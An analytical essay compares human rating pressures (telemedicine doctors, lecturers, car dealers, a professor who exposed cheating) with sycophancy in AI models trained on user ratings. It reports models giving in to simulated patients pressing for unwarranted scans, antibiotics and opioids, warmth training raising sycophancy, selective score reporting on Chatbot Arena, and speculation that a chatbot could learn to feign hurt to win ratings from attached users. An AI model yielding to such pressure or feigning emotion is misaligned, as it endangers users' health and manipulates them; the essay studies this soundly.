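A model that tells users what they want to hear is much like a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to please a patient. In Peng and colleagues' test, simulated patients spent ten rounds pressing for treatment that guidelines advise against. Across all the models, the patients got a CT scan for a headache in 44% of conversations, antibiotics for sinusitis in 38% and opioids for back pain in 27%. Models may refuse opioids more often because the drugs' dangers are better known than the harm from an unnecessary scan.

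The models differed even more than the video doctors did. All had instructions to follow the guidelines, but two never gave in and one gave in every time. Peng and colleagues ran the test in October 2025, so current models may do better. The test shows that models can yield to pressure, but it doesn't show that training on ratings made them do so, because the patients didn't rate anyone.

The remedies match less closely. Video doctors could avoid most of the drop in ratings by prescribing something milder, such as a nasal spray. A model that has to disagree with a user might do the same by using a sympathetic tone. The two models that never gave in had instructions to be empathetic, but Peng and colleagues didn't measure how well they communicated or whether a real patient would have been satisfied.

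A model that explains a wrong answer confidently resembles a fluent lecturer who teaches no more than a halting one. In both cases, people judge the explanation to be good because it is easy to follow. But an instructor can read the same script smoothly or haltingly, whereas changing a model's manner can also change the content of its answers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a paper on medical sycophancy, cites research in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. According to that research's title, training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. That would be worse than the effect in most of the lecture experiments, where a better manner either helped students learn or made little difference.

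Dealerships that keep unhappy customers away from surveys are a looser match for companies that test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Both report a favourable selection of results, but new votes on Chatbot Arena gradually correct a lucky score, while nothing similar corrects a survey sent to a false address. Arena has also tightened its rules. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested before release is the one they will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it has tested the public version.

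*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are, not how well models perform in long and important tasks. Part of its evidence is private testing, which shows that companies can exploit the ranking but doesn't show what voters reward. Voters usually can't see whether advice worked out, so the ranking may still miss a lot, but this problem is separate from selective entry.

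The car salesperson who begs customers for a ten has no clear counterpart in AI yet. A model has no bonus to lose, so a plea would give a paid rater little reason to be generous. Developers could also easily find pleas in conversation logs. Pleading might work better on users who feel attached to a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe people who treat Claude as a romantic partner and are distressed by the thought of losing it. If some of them gave higher ratings when a chatbot seemed hurt, training on those ratings could teach it to seem hurt.

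### Which precedents to rely on

Video doctors are probably the most informative precedent. Their patients, like chatbot users, have one short conversation, often hope for a particular answer and can rate the conversation immediately. Medical guidelines also provide a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the rating. The studies don't show whether the ratings caused the prescribing. An AI developer is in a better position than a telemedicine company to run an experiment testing whether ratings have this kind of effect.

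The Dr. Fox lecture, in which an actor impressed an audience with nonsense, is overused as an analogy for chatbots that are fluent and wrong. The original study can't show that students' ratings depend largely on personality rather than content, although Farnam Street's *rating teachers is educational seduction* still concludes that they do. In the controlled version, the lectures with higher ratings were mostly the ones that taught students more.

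Farnam Street also describes a less famous case that is closer to the problem with AI. Panagiotis Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, confronted his students about cheating, and 22 of the 108 admitted it. His average rating then fell by about a point. This is only one class, but the students seem to have marked him down for telling them something true that they didn't want to hear, rather than for his manner.
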